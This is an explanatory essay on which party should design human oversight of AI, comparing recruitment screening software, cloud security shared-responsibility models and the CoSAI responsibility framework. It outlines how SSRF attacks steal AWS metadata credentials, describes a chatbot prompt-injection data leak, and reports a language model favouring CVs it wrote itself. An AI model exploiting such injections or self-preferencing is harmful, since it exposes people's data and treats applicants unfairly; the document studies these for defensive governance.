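# Who should design human oversight of AI: the model provider or the deployer?

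## The problem: one party knows the failures, another builds the review

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor an AI system's output, judge whether it is right, and correct or stop the system when it is not. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies rely on it when software influences who gets a job, a loan, a treatment or a benefit. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the authority to override them, and intentions that suit the role. Several organisations that know different things usually have to arrange these conditions in advance.

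An employer might screen thousands of job applications with software from a recruitment vendor, which built it on another company's general-purpose language model. The company that trained the model is the model provider. The vendor is the application builder, because it turns the model into a product for a particular use. The employer is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work and is responsible for the recruiters who operate it. (The EU AI Act divides these roles differently and calls the application builder of a high-risk system its "provider".) One firm can hold two or all three of these roles.

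Pinpoint, a recruitment software company, is one example of this pattern. It says it uses only OpenAI's language models and accesses them through the same public interface as any other OpenAI customer. Pinpoint's own customers are employers who may never deal with OpenAI.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along such a chain. Model providers know the limits of their models but not how others will use them. The firms in the middle adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, yet they are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisations at the end understand their own use best but may never hear about failures that others found further up the chain.

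### Five jobs

Designing oversight involves five jobs: knowing the model's failure modes (the recognisable ways it goes wrong), choosing which outputs people will review, building the review interface (the screen or procedure they use), finding and training the reviewers, and measuring whether they catch errors. In the recruitment example, the three parties typically bring the following to each job.

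| Job | Model provider | Application builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the failure modes | Tests across many uses; access to the model's internals | Tests of its own prompts and product | Local data; errors its staff notice |
| Choosing what people review | Can name risky kinds of case | Decides which filters and sorting the product offers | Knows the stakes and the volume; picks the settings |
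| Building the review interface | Little, beyond signals such as confidence scores | Builds the screen | Configures the screen |
| Staffing and training reviewers | Can supply facts for training | Can supply instructions for the product | Hires, trains, sets workload and authority |
| Measuring whether reviewers catch errors | Sees little unless others report back | Holds records of outputs and reviewers' actions | Can re-check decisions; learns some outcomes |

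Some failure modes are hard for an employer to imagine. For instance, a language model that rates CVs might favour CVs that it wrote itself. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a test for this in which several language models wrote new versions of human-written CVs, and a model then had to choose between its own version and one by a human or another model. To use such a result, an employer would need to know which model its vendor uses and have some idea of how many applicants write with the same one. The employer is probably better placed to estimate that number than the vendor or the model provider.

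The vendor's knowledge is incomplete too. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that a downstream developer cannot probe somebody else's model as it would its own. *Position is Power* (2025) adds that each organisation sees only its own system prompts, which are the standing instructions that a firm places ahead of a user's request. So if the software starts to disfavour a group of applicants, the vendor cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another firm's earlier prompt or the combination. When asked how it prevents bias, Pinpoint first says that it uses OpenAI's models, which it credits with "extensive bias mitigation". It also runs its own evaluations before each release, and says it is reviewing outside firms for an independent audit.

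More disclosure by model providers would fix only part of this. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the organisation at the end of the chain. Suppliers withhold some knowledge, most likely for commercial reasons. Sometimes a supplier does not know it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when components from different firms interact, so they first appear in use.

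The product combines the second and third jobs. In Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, a guide to one vendor's screening tool, the employer writes the criteria and the AI marks each applicant as meeting them, not meeting them, or undecided. Recruiters can open the reasoning behind each mark, filter applicants by result, and act on a whole filtered list at once, so the filter helps determine whose CV gets a proper reading. Vivian's *How we use artificial intelligence*, a notice to applicants from a company that uses the tool, states that it "does not score or rank candidates" and that recruiters review all its results. But Ashby's guide describes an optional column that shows the percentage of criteria each candidate meets, which recruiters can sort by. Each employer's settings therefore determine whether reviewers see something like a ranking, and the model provider cannot see those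 settings.

Staffing is almost entirely the deployer's responsibility, and poor staffing can undo good work on everything else. In *Manage inbound application volume with AI-Assisted Application Review*, Ashby's announcement of the feature, Ramirez reports that the company's head of talent used it to review 1,500 applications in six hours, or about 14 seconds each. The EDPS describes a worse case from Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

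An employer seldom finds out that it rejected somebody it should have hired. The vendor has better records. Pinpoint logs the full prompt and response of every request, and Ashby lets recruiters flag an evaluation as wrong. Pinpoint also says that OpenAI does not store the data it receives, which protects applicants but prevents OpenAI from studying how its model errs on their CVs. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argues that deployers need channels for reporting problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, also calls for information about intended uses to pass down the chain and information about actual impacts to pass back up.

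### What the provider's knowledge is worth

Suppose the employer's software screens 10,000 applications. 500 of them are of a type the model provider knows is risky, and the software gets 30% of those wrong. It gets 1% of the other 9,500 wrong. That makes 150 errors in the small group and 95 in the large one, or 245 in all. The employer's staff have time to review 500 applications.

If they choose the 500 at random, they can expect about 12 errors among them (500 × 245/10,000). Reviewing the risky type instead would take the same number of hours, and those cases include 150 errors.

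If reviewers notice only 60% of the errors they look at, they make about 7 corrections in the random sample and 90 in the risky group. Reviewers of the risky group would have to miss more than nine errors in ten before perfect reviewers of the random sample did as well. Better reviewing also helps more when the cases are well chosen, since raising the catch rate from 60% to 100% adds 5 corrections in the random sample and 60 in the risky group. So the party that chooses the cases and the party that trains the reviewers each depend on the other's work.

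The example favours the provider because it assumes that somebody can recognise the risky type in this employer's data, that the 30% rate from the provider's tests holds there too, and that every error matters equally.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports measured results from finance. Three language models answered numerical questions about company filings, and a simple classifier used each model's internal activations to estimate which answers were wrong. For one model on one set of questions, reviewing the 20% of answers ranked most suspect would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 20% under random selection. Ranking answers by the model's own judgment of whether they were true would catch 37%, without requiring access to the model's internals. The classifier's gain over chance is a little more than twofold, compared with twelvefold in the invented example, because real errors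 are less tightly clustered.

The classifier works only for someone who can read the model's internals. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can do that, but a vendor like Pinpoint, which reaches the model through an interface, cannot. The classifier also lost accuracy when Wang moved it from one set of financial questions to another. Even the best technical signal here needed correct answers from the task at hand, which the deployer is most likely to have.

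The assumption that every error matters equally gives the deployer a larger part still. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose to rank outputs for review by this formula:

review value = (risk of error × ease of correction × impact) / cost of review

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by risk alone sent almost as many wrong answers to review as the full formula did. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the errors the formula selected, compared with 43 of those selected by risk alone. The formula also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because in this test they tended to be hard to correct. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, and Park and colleagues simply assigned those values by type of error. In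 the recruitment example, the employer would have to supply them. Unlike the model provider, it knows which posts are hard to fill and what a wrongful rejection could cost it in court.

### Why reviewers miss errors in front of them

The 60% catch rate represents several factors, including haste. The best-studied is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

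Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people screening CVs follow biased AI recommendations. Their 528 participants had four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two white and two non-white candidates had similarly strong CVs, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Without AI advice, or with even-handed advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Under a milder bias, which the researchers modelled on real systems, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Some participants who rated the advice as poor still moved towards it.

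These were paid online participants, so professionals might do better, though interviews give some reason for doubt. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals, who overwhelmingly felt in charge of their hiring decisions, although many rarely questioned or verified what the AI gave them. One felt in control even though they could move candidates approved by an AI agent on to interview "almost blindly".

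Evidence from Denmark points the other way. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggested candidates and then searched for more themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone or of recruiters alone. Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, the set-up differs from Wilson's in ways that a designer controls. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, and its recruiters also run their own searches, whereas Wilson's participants chose from a short list with the AI's recommendation beside it. Some of reviewers' apparent weakness probably comes from the design of their screen and task.

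Wilson's experiment included an unqualified candidate as an attention check, and participants picked that person in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%. An employer could measure its own reviewers in a similar way, by planting applications with known answers in the review queue and counting how many its recruiters get right.

### Telling, defaults and built-in checks

Suppose the model provider has identified the risky type of CV. There are three ways for that knowledge to reach the recruiter's desk.

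The provider can tell people about the failures in a model card (a document that describes a model's tests and limits), a manual or a warning. This takes little effort and leaves every decision with those who know the local facts. It works only if the vendor reads the notice and passes it on, and the employer changes what its recruiters review. If one employer in four did so and the rest kept sampling at random, reviewers at the average employer in the invented example would see about 47 errors instead of 150. The EDPS holds that it is not enough for operators to know a system's limitations, and that systems also need safeguards against operating beyond them.

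A default is a setting that applies unless the customer changes it. The vendor could ship the software with risky CVs first in the review queue. Employers would benefit even if they read none of the vendor's guidance, and they could still change the order, for good reasons or bad. Pinpoint uses a different kind of default, leaving every AI feature off until the customer turns it on.

A built-in check is a step that the user cannot skip. For example, the software could block a rejection for a risky CV until a recruiter has opened the CV and recorded a decision. Products can also combine a compulsory step with a warning. Ashby requires employers to run their screening criteria through an automatic test for vagueness and for breaches of equal-opportunity rules. It advises against using criteria that fail, but employers can still use them.

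A model provider that sells access to its model can disclose the model's failures on its own. Setting defaults and building checks into the review queue requires control of the product, which the vendor has in this example. These measures also apply one estimate of the risk to every customer. If the employer receives 2,000 CVs of the risky type instead of 500, a compulsory check demands four times the reviews that its staff have time for, and recruiters under that pressure may click through without reading carefully. Reviewers who notice one error in ten would find 15 of the 150 errors in the original example, barely more than the 12 that attentive colleagues would find by picking applications at random.

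## Cloud security: what customers did with the provider's advice

Cloud computing companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. The provider learns how attackers break into its systems, and each customer decides how to set up the part it rents. AI model providers and deployers are in much the same position. The comparison is useful because cloud providers have written down which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's, and a security company has counted for several years how many customers did their part.

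### Who secures what

Cloud providers publish a shared responsibility model, a table that assigns each security task to the provider, the customer or both. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that splits one physical computer among many customers, while the customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever it puts there.

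The customer's share of the work depends on the service. A company that rents a bare machine has to update the operating system itself, whereas the provider of an email service does that for its subscribers. AWS and Google Cloud describe the division roughly as follows.

| What the customer buys | Examples | Provider secures | Customer secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Amazon EC2, Google Compute Engine | Buildings, hardware, network | Operating system, applications, firewall settings, data, access |
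| Managed platforms | Google App Engine, BigQuery | All of that, plus the operating system and platform | Data; shares application settings and access with the provider |
| Finished applications | Google Workspace | Nearly everything | Who has access, and which data it stores |

Microsoft, which now extends the shared responsibility model to AI services, says customers remain responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management whichever kind of service they buy. AWS also lists tasks that each side must do for itself, such as training its own employees.

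Google Cloud criticizes the model it describes. To do its share, a customer must understand every service it uses and every setting on each one, and the services keep changing. Google attributes most cloud breaches to wrong settings, and argues that the model "stops short" of helping customers become more secure. It wants providers to start customers off with a secure configuration, an approach it calls "shared fate". Google has a commercial reason to say this, since many of the remedies it lists are its own products. But a 2019 breach at an AWS customer illustrates the problem.

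### The Capital One breach

A program on a rented AWS machine, which AWS calls an instance, often needs credentials to read files stored elsewhere in the customer's account. Writing a permanent password into the program would be risky, because anyone who saw the code could copy it. AWS therefore gives each instance an Instance Metadata Service (IMDS), at a fixed address that only software on that instance can reach. When the program sends a request, the service returns facts about the instance and, if the customer has given the instance a role, temporary credentials with that role's permissions.

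The first version, IMDSv1, answers any simple request that comes from the instance. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023) explains how attackers exploit this through server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means tricking a web application into making a request on the attacker's behalf:

1. The attacker finds an application on the instance that will fetch a web address supplied by a visitor.
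2. The attacker supplies the address of the metadata service.
3. The application sends the request from inside the instance, so the service replies with the credentials.
4. The application passes the reply to the attacker, who can now use the credentials to enter the customer's account.

In July 2019 the US bank Capital One revealed that an intruder had taken customer data from servers the bank rented from AWS. The theft affected 106 million people in the United States and Canada, according to a letter from two US senators reported by CIO Dive. Krebs on Security (2019) traced the problem in part to a misconfigured firewall that Capital One ran on AWS. In a letter quoted by SecureWorld, AWS said that the intruder had "broader permissions" once inside, and that it believed the attack used server-side request forgery.

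The firewall let the request through, the metadata service answered it, and the stolen credentials gave access to more than they should have. Under the shared responsibility model, Capital One was responsible for the firewall settings and the permissions, but the metadata service was an AWS product.

AWS's chief information security officer, Stephen Schmidt, blamed the firewall. He said AWS gives customers "clear guidance" on protecting themselves from SSRF, American Banker reported. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They pointed out that Google and Microsoft had built mandatory protections against SSRF into their clouds. Nextgov's *Senators Push FTC to Investigate Amazon’s Role in Capital One Hack* (2019) quotes their claim that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness. Wyden had already shown Amazon a tweet by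 a Netflix security engineer who had asked for an extra layer of protection on the metadata service, according to Compliance Alliance.

The shared responsibility model determined who had to configure the firewall, but not whether AWS should have built a metadata service that could withstand a firewall mistake. Security experts had discussed the weakness publicly for five years, according to the senators, so AWS had good reason to expect that some customer would eventually misconfigure the firewall.

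### A safer version that customers had to enforce

AWS released a second version, IMDSv2, in November 2019. It requires a program to open a session with an unusual type of request (an HTTP PUT), receive a secret token, and present the token with every later request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls block PUT requests. The new version also does not issue tokens for requests that carry the usual mark of a forwarding server. By default, the reply containing the token expires after one step across the network, which should keep the token from leaving the instance.

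AWS left both versions running on every instance and recommended that customers turn off version 1, which is called enforcing IMDSv2. This last step matters most because an attacker can still send requests to version 1 while it is on, even if all of the customer's own programs have moved to version 2.

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, has measured how many instances enforce it.

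| Year | Instances enforcing IMDSv2 | What AWS had changed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | Published advice; customers could enforce it themselves |
| 2023 | 21% | Amazon Linux 2023, a new operating system image, enforces it by default |
| 2024 | 32% | Quick launches from the web console enforce it; customers can make it the default for an account |
| 2025 | About 50% | The defaults of 2023 and 2024 had covered another year of launches |

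The 2022 figure comes from Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), which found that 93% of instances did not enforce the new version. The 2023 figure comes from Datadog (2023), the third from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), and the last from Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (2025). Datadog's 2026 edition has no comparable number.

All these samples come from Datadog's own customers, and Datadog gains when companies worry about their settings. The sample also grew from just over 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands afterwards, so some of the early rise may reflect different customers. But the organisations in the 2022 sample had bought a cloud security product and were probably more careful than average, which makes 7% after almost three years of advice look worse.

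Datadog blamed the lack of secure defaults, since a new instance still accepted version 1 unless the customer disabled it. The share then rose fastest while AWS was changing its defaults, which suggests the new defaults helped. But awareness of the problem was also growing. Datadog credits both, and there is no comparison group to separate their effects.

AWS was slow to change its defaults. In *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), it planned that new instance types would accept only version 2 from the middle of 2024, more than four years after that version launched. Even then, customers could turn version 1 back on. In March 2024, AWS announced an account-wide setting, but it applied only to customers who chose it, one region at a time (AWS, 2024). According to the security blog christophetd, the change "still leaves us with insecure defaults by default".

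### Was it too hard to switch?

Some customers had good reason to wait, because turning off version 1 breaks any program that still depends on it. But in Datadog's 2024 data, about 70% of instances had used only version 2 in the previous two weeks, so Datadog concluded that their owners could have enforced version 2 without affecting how they worked. Only 32% of instances enforced it. If all of those were among the 70%, another 38% were ready for the change but their owners hadn't made it. Those make up more than half of the 68% that still accepted version 1.

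The claim of no effect is probably a little too strong. Two weeks of data would miss a program that runs once a quarter. Datadog also relied on AWS's activity logs, which record what programs do with their credentials and so would miss programs that use the metadata service only for other things. Datadog's own monitoring agent, for example, uses it to find the machine's name, and *Migrating Datadog Agent to IMDSv2* (Shiina, 2026) examines how those names change when a customer requires version 2 without other adjustments. Still, it would take a great many missed programs to close a gap of 38 percentage points.

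Among instances launched in the two weeks before Datadog collected its 2024 data, 42% enforced version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. This gap would be expected if defaults matter, because a default applies when an instance is launched and doesn't change existing ones. But the gap may have other causes, since new instances also tend to run newer software, and companies that replace their machines often may be better organised in general. The other 58% of new instances still accepted version 1, five years after AWS had advised against it.

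Organisations also differed widely. In 2024, 23% enforced version 2 on all their instances and 22% on none. The 23% that followed the advice completely is close to the assumption in the previous section's recruitment example that one employer in four would act on a model provider's warning. The organisations here had five years to follow the advice, and defaults gave them some help towards the end.

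Large customers seem to have done worse than small ones. In 2024 the average organisation enforced version 2 on 47% of its instances, but the overall share was only 32%. The average counts every organisation equally, so it can exceed the overall share only if organisations with many instances tend to enforce version 2 on a smaller share of them. Large organisations usually have bigger security teams, but they also have more old programs and more people to ask about them.

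### What changed defaults did elsewhere

Cloud storage is a second test case. Companies have repeatedly exposed medical records, financial records and database backups by leaving storage open to anyone on the internet. AWS has blocked public access to new storage buckets by default since April 2023, and Microsoft has done the same for new Azure storage accounts since November 2023.

Datadog found that 5% of Azure storage containers were effectively public in 2023, and 2.6% in 2024. On AWS, the share of public buckets barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Datadog nonetheless calls secure defaults "extremely powerful" for removing this kind of error.

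The AWS figures give that conclusion little support but do not refute it. Both figures date from after the default changed in April 2023, so they cannot show a drop that happened at that time. The default also leaves older buckets as they were. If it had prevented every new public bucket, and customers had added a fifth more buckets over the year, the share of public buckets would have fallen only to 1.25%. Some of the remaining public buckets may be public on purpose, though Datadog excluded those set up as websites.

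The new default alone probably doesn't explain the fall on Azure. New private containers could have halved the share by themselves only if they had nearly doubled the total number of containers in about a year. It seems more likely that some customers also closed old containers, or that Datadog's sample changed.

The share of AWS buckets with a block on public access, which prevents someone from later making them public by mistake, did rise from 73% to 79%. By 2025, according to Tafani-Dereeper, adoption was levelling off. This fits a default that quickly covers new buckets but covers old ones only if their owners turn it on.

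Customers sometimes change a default for the better. Amazon's managed service for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has audit logs turned off by default. In 2024 a little over a quarter of the clusters in Datadog's data had no such logs, so customers had turned them on for most of the others. Turning on a log rarely breaks anything, and a company under investigation will want one. Advice probably works better when it is this easy to follow and the benefit is this obvious.

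The most recent example is Azure Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for using AI models. A customer's program can log in to such a service with short-lived credentials or with a long-lived key, a fixed string that works for anyone who holds it. Thieves look for these keys because they can resell the access. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, reports that Azure Foundry creates long-lived keys by default and that 97% of the organisations using it keep that default.

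By comparison, 17% of organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, AWS's equivalent, use its long-lived keys, as do nearly half of those that use Google's Gemini. These two figures count organisations that use the keys, while the Azure figure counts organisations where the keys exist, whether or not a developer uses them. The 97% is therefore good evidence that customers seldom change this setting, but poor evidence that Azure's customers rely on keys more than others do.

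Datadog explains that cloud companies offer long-lived keys to make their AI services easier to adopt, which also complicates the case for letting providers choose. A provider picking a default has at least two aims, protecting customers and winning them, and here the second seems to have prevailed. Customers then kept the riskier setting at about the rate one would hope to see for a safe one.

### Snowflake makes a second login step compulsory

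Snowflake, which stores and analyses other firms' data in the cloud, went further than changing a default. In 2024 intruders used stolen passwords to log in to many of its customers' accounts and took data belonging to companies including Ticketmaster and AT&T. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, reported that June that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. It found no evidence that the intruders had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Malware had collected the passwords from other computers, in some cases years earlier, and the customers had never changed them.

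The accounts that the intruders entered did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Snowflake offered it but left customers to make sure their employees used it. Cloud providers generally make customers responsible for managing access, and customers commonly leave some of that work undone. Datadog found in October 2023 that about a fifth of the AWS users it counted, and a similar share on Azure, had logged in without a second factor.

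Snowflake changed the rules in stages. In July 2024 it let customers' administrators require multi-factor authentication for all their users. That autumn it made the requirement the default for people in newly created accounts. In December it announced a plan to block password-only logins, first for people and later for older programs that still used passwords, and to finish in November 2025.

Requiring a second login factor takes very little understanding of a customer's business, because hardly any company wants a stolen password to be enough to log in. The thefts didn't show that Snowflake understood its customers' businesses better than they did, but it could see the problem across all of them, while each customer saw only its own logins. An oversight rule for AI is a stronger candidate for central design when it likewise requires little knowledge of the deployer's business and addresses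 a problem that the provider can see across its customers.

### When strict settings break things

The main objection to strict settings is that a provider cannot tell what they will break. Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) warns that enforcing IMDSv2 before a company has found all its programs that still use version 1 "may disrupt critical services". Finding them can be laborious, because one instance may run many programs in separate containers, and AWS's simplest measure shows only that something on the instance used version 1, not which container. The company then has to work out which team owns the program, and that team has to update it.

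Part of version 2's protection can also block legitimate programs. The reply carrying the token expires after one network step, which can stop a program in a container from receiving it. Amazon Linux 2023 therefore allows two steps, as Datadog Security Labs notes. AWS had to loosen this rule to make the rest of the protection usable as a default.

The usual answer is to enforce in phases. AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* lays out this order:

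1. Count the calls that each instance makes to version 1 and find the programs responsible.
2. Update those programs.
3. Once the count reaches zero, turn version 1 off on that instance. This takes effect without a restart, and AWS provides a second count of rejected calls, so that the customer can see whether it missed something.
4. Make version 2 the default for new instances.
5. Block the launch of any instance that would accept version 1.

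This divides the work sensibly. AWS can build the counters and switches once for everyone, while the customer traces its programs and decides when each is ready, which AWS could not do from outside. The 2024 data suggest that the objection applied to a minority of instances at any one time, and a phased plan lets the other instances go ahead without waiting.

A company can complete the last step of AWS's phased plan and still have its oldest machines exposed, because that step does not change existing instances that already accept version 1. When AWS launched version 2, it set no date for ending version 1 and promised to keep supporting it. Snowflake also phased its plan but set a deadline, so a customer that did nothing would still end up with the safer login.

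A model provider or application builder that wanted to phase in human review would find some of this harder to copy. AWS can count calls to the old version and knows it is safe to proceed when there are none. A recruitment vendor has no equally simple way to measure whether an employer's staff are ready for a compulsory check, or whether they are reading the CVs they approve. Human review also takes up somebody's time with every case, whereas the protection from turning off IMDSv1 needs almost no further attention.

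## Responsibility tables written for AI systems

Several organisations have now written responsibility tables for AI like those cloud providers publish. One of the most detailed is in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that produces security guidance. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. CoSAI's announcement (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors. AWS had not published an equivalent for AI by then, according to the framework.

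### Five layers and one accountable party

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers and lists who is responsible for each. It calls the application builder the "application developer" and the deployer the "end user/organization".

| Layer | What it covers | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business & Usage | Policies, legal compliance, decisions about where to use AI | Deployer |
| AI Information | Data, including what the system may read or keep | Deployer and model provider |
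| AI Application | The product and its safety systems | Application builder and agent platform |
| AI Platform | The services that run the model | Cloud provider and model provider |
| AI Model Provider | Training data, testing and documentation of the model | Model provider |

Most layers involve more than one company, but CoSAI's main rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". In the management terms CoSAI borrows, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. The rule works only once someone has divided each layer into activities small enough to have a single accountable party.

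The division also depends on how much the customer buys ready-made, which CoSAI calls the operating model. There are four:

- a finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot;
- a platform for building applications on other companies' models, such as Amazon Bedrock;
- a platform for building agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software;
- rented machines on which the customer runs a model itself.

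The customer generally does more of the work further down this list. An employer that buys finished screening software configures it, sets the business rules and trains its recruiters, while the vendor designs the product and its safety systems. If the employer built its own tool on Bedrock, it would also design the tool and its safety systems.

CoSAI's summary of the four operating models is harder to follow than its rule, because it gives every layer two owners when the machines are rented. It marks each layer as "customer-owned", which its key defines as full customer accountability, and also as "provider-managed", which means that the provider owns and operates it. The detailed tables resolve most of this conflict.

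### Where human oversight appears

These rows from CoSAI's detailed tables relate most directly to oversight. The cloud provider, omitted here, has a supporting role in every row.

| Activity | Model provider | Agent platform | Application builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User training | Supports | Supports | Responsible | Accountable |
| Usage policy and administrative controls | Not involved | Supports | Responsible | Accountable |
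| Application design | Not involved | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
| Application safety systems | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Supports | Supports | Not involved |

The tables have no row for human review. CoSAI comes closest in a short passage on human override, which requires that people be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. Application builders must build the override mechanism, and deployers are accountable for override policies and training. If the agent runs on an agent platform, the platform supplies override mechanisms and monitoring dashboards, and its customer writes the escalation rules. The passage assigns no role to the model provider.

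That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for a stop button, because the builder knows how to halt the software and the deployer knows when halting it is worth the disruption. Reviewing ordinary output involves more decisions, such as which cases people look at and what information they see with each one, and CoSAI doesn't assign those separately.

Some of the assignments are also hard to apply. For application design, CoSAI makes the builder accountable and the deployer responsible. Taken literally, this would require an employer to do the design work on software it bought ready-made. CoSAI probably means that the employer configures the product, but a vendor and an employer in a dispute might not agree on that.

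### Autonomy levels

CoSAI adjusts accountability to how independently an agent works, using six levels adapted from a scale for self-driving vehicles.

| Level | What the person does | CoSAI's example | Who mainly answers for the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everything; the software only informs | Search | Deployer or user |
| L1 | Starts each action | Code completion | Deployer or user |
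| L2 | Approves plans | Document drafting | Application builder |
| L3 | Watches the agent work | Automated testing | Application builder |
| L4 | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application builder and agent platform |
| L5 | Reviews afterwards | Research agents | Application builder and agent platform |

The less a person does, the more the outcome depends on the product, so it makes sense for accountability to move towards the companies that built it. The deployer is still accountable for the limits within which an L4 or L5 agent works. But CoSAI breaks its own rule at those levels by giving the builder and the agent platform "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. It advises deployers of L5 agents to settle the matter by contract.

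The level also determines how much testing CoSAI expects. At L2 and L3, companies should test the override mechanism every quarter. At L4 and L5, they should test the kill switch every month or after each deployment. L0 and L1 need no override tests, because a person starts every action.

The screening software described earlier, which marks applications and leaves the decision to recruiters, would fall at L0 or L1. The employer would be responsible for nearly everything. The vendor would have to provide an interface that supports informed decisions, but neither party would have to test whether recruiters can overrule the software in practice. Yet in the CV experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants mostly followed a strongly biased AI that could only make recommendations. CoSAI's levels measure what software may do without permission, not how readily people defer to it, which is the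 larger risk in CV screening.

CoSAI also gives an example of how people might intervene when an agent goes wrong.

| Tier | Trigger | Response | Time allowed | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Minor threshold breach | Soft guidance | No fixed limit | Automated |
| T2 | Agent nears a boundary | Redirect the agent | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3 | Policy breach | Pause and review | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
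| T4 | Safety violation | Halt | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | "Existential risk" | Emergency shutdown | Immediate | Security chief or executive |

A ten-second halt is realistic only if somebody is already watching, and the deployer would normally have to pay for that person. Every tier also starts only when a person or a monitoring system notices a trigger. When screening software wrongly marks a good applicant as failing the criteria, it usually breaches no threshold, so nobody is alerted.

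### One data leak, four parties

CoSAI's main worked example is a customer-service chatbot connected to a company database. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means feeding the model text that it treats as instructions, to get past the chatbot's safeguards and extract customers' personal data. CoSAI divides accountability as follows:

1. The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting the weakness in its model card.
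2. The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' systems separate, that limit how far the damage spreads.
3. The application builder answers for the chatbot's guardrails, its checks on input, and the access controls that should have kept it away from personal data.
4. The deployer answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents.

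CoSAI argues that without a division of responsibilities, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. Dividing responsibilities lets the companies ask which controls failed and who has to fix each one. That should speed up repairs after a leak, but it does less to prevent leaks. The builder's guardrails depend partly on what the model provider has documented, and CoSAI gives nobody the task of checking that the builder read the model card and acted on it.

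How suppliers divide responsibility may also matter little to the person harmed. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about $812. According to CoSAI, nobody at the airline had been clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise.

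### Who puts a failure mode in front of the recruiter?

Suppose a model provider finds that its model favours CVs the model wrote. Under CoSAI's framework, the provider must test for bias and document the model's limitations. The recruitment vendor is accountable for the design of its product. The employer is accountable for training its recruiters, but the vendor is responsible for delivering that training.

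Recruiters will see a warning beside the affected CVs only if the vendor reads the model card, works out which applications the bias might affect, and changes the product. This job falls to the vendor by implication, because the vendor controls the interface, but CoSAI doesn't list it as an activity or ask for evidence that anyone has done it. The model provider could produce its model card, the vendor its safety tests and the employer its training records even if nobody had told the recruiters about the bias.

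One more row would probably fix this on paper. It would make the application builder accountable for turning each documented failure mode into a rule about what people review and what they see. The model provider would supply test cases, and the deployer would supply local error rates and the number of cases its staff can handle.

### The Cloud Security Alliance: everyone supervises

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, has a longer list. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains. They cover five roles: model providers, cloud providers, application providers, AI customers, and "orchestrated service providers", who work between models and applications. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the matrix comes with a 320-question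 questionnaire that organisations can use to assess themselves or their vendors.

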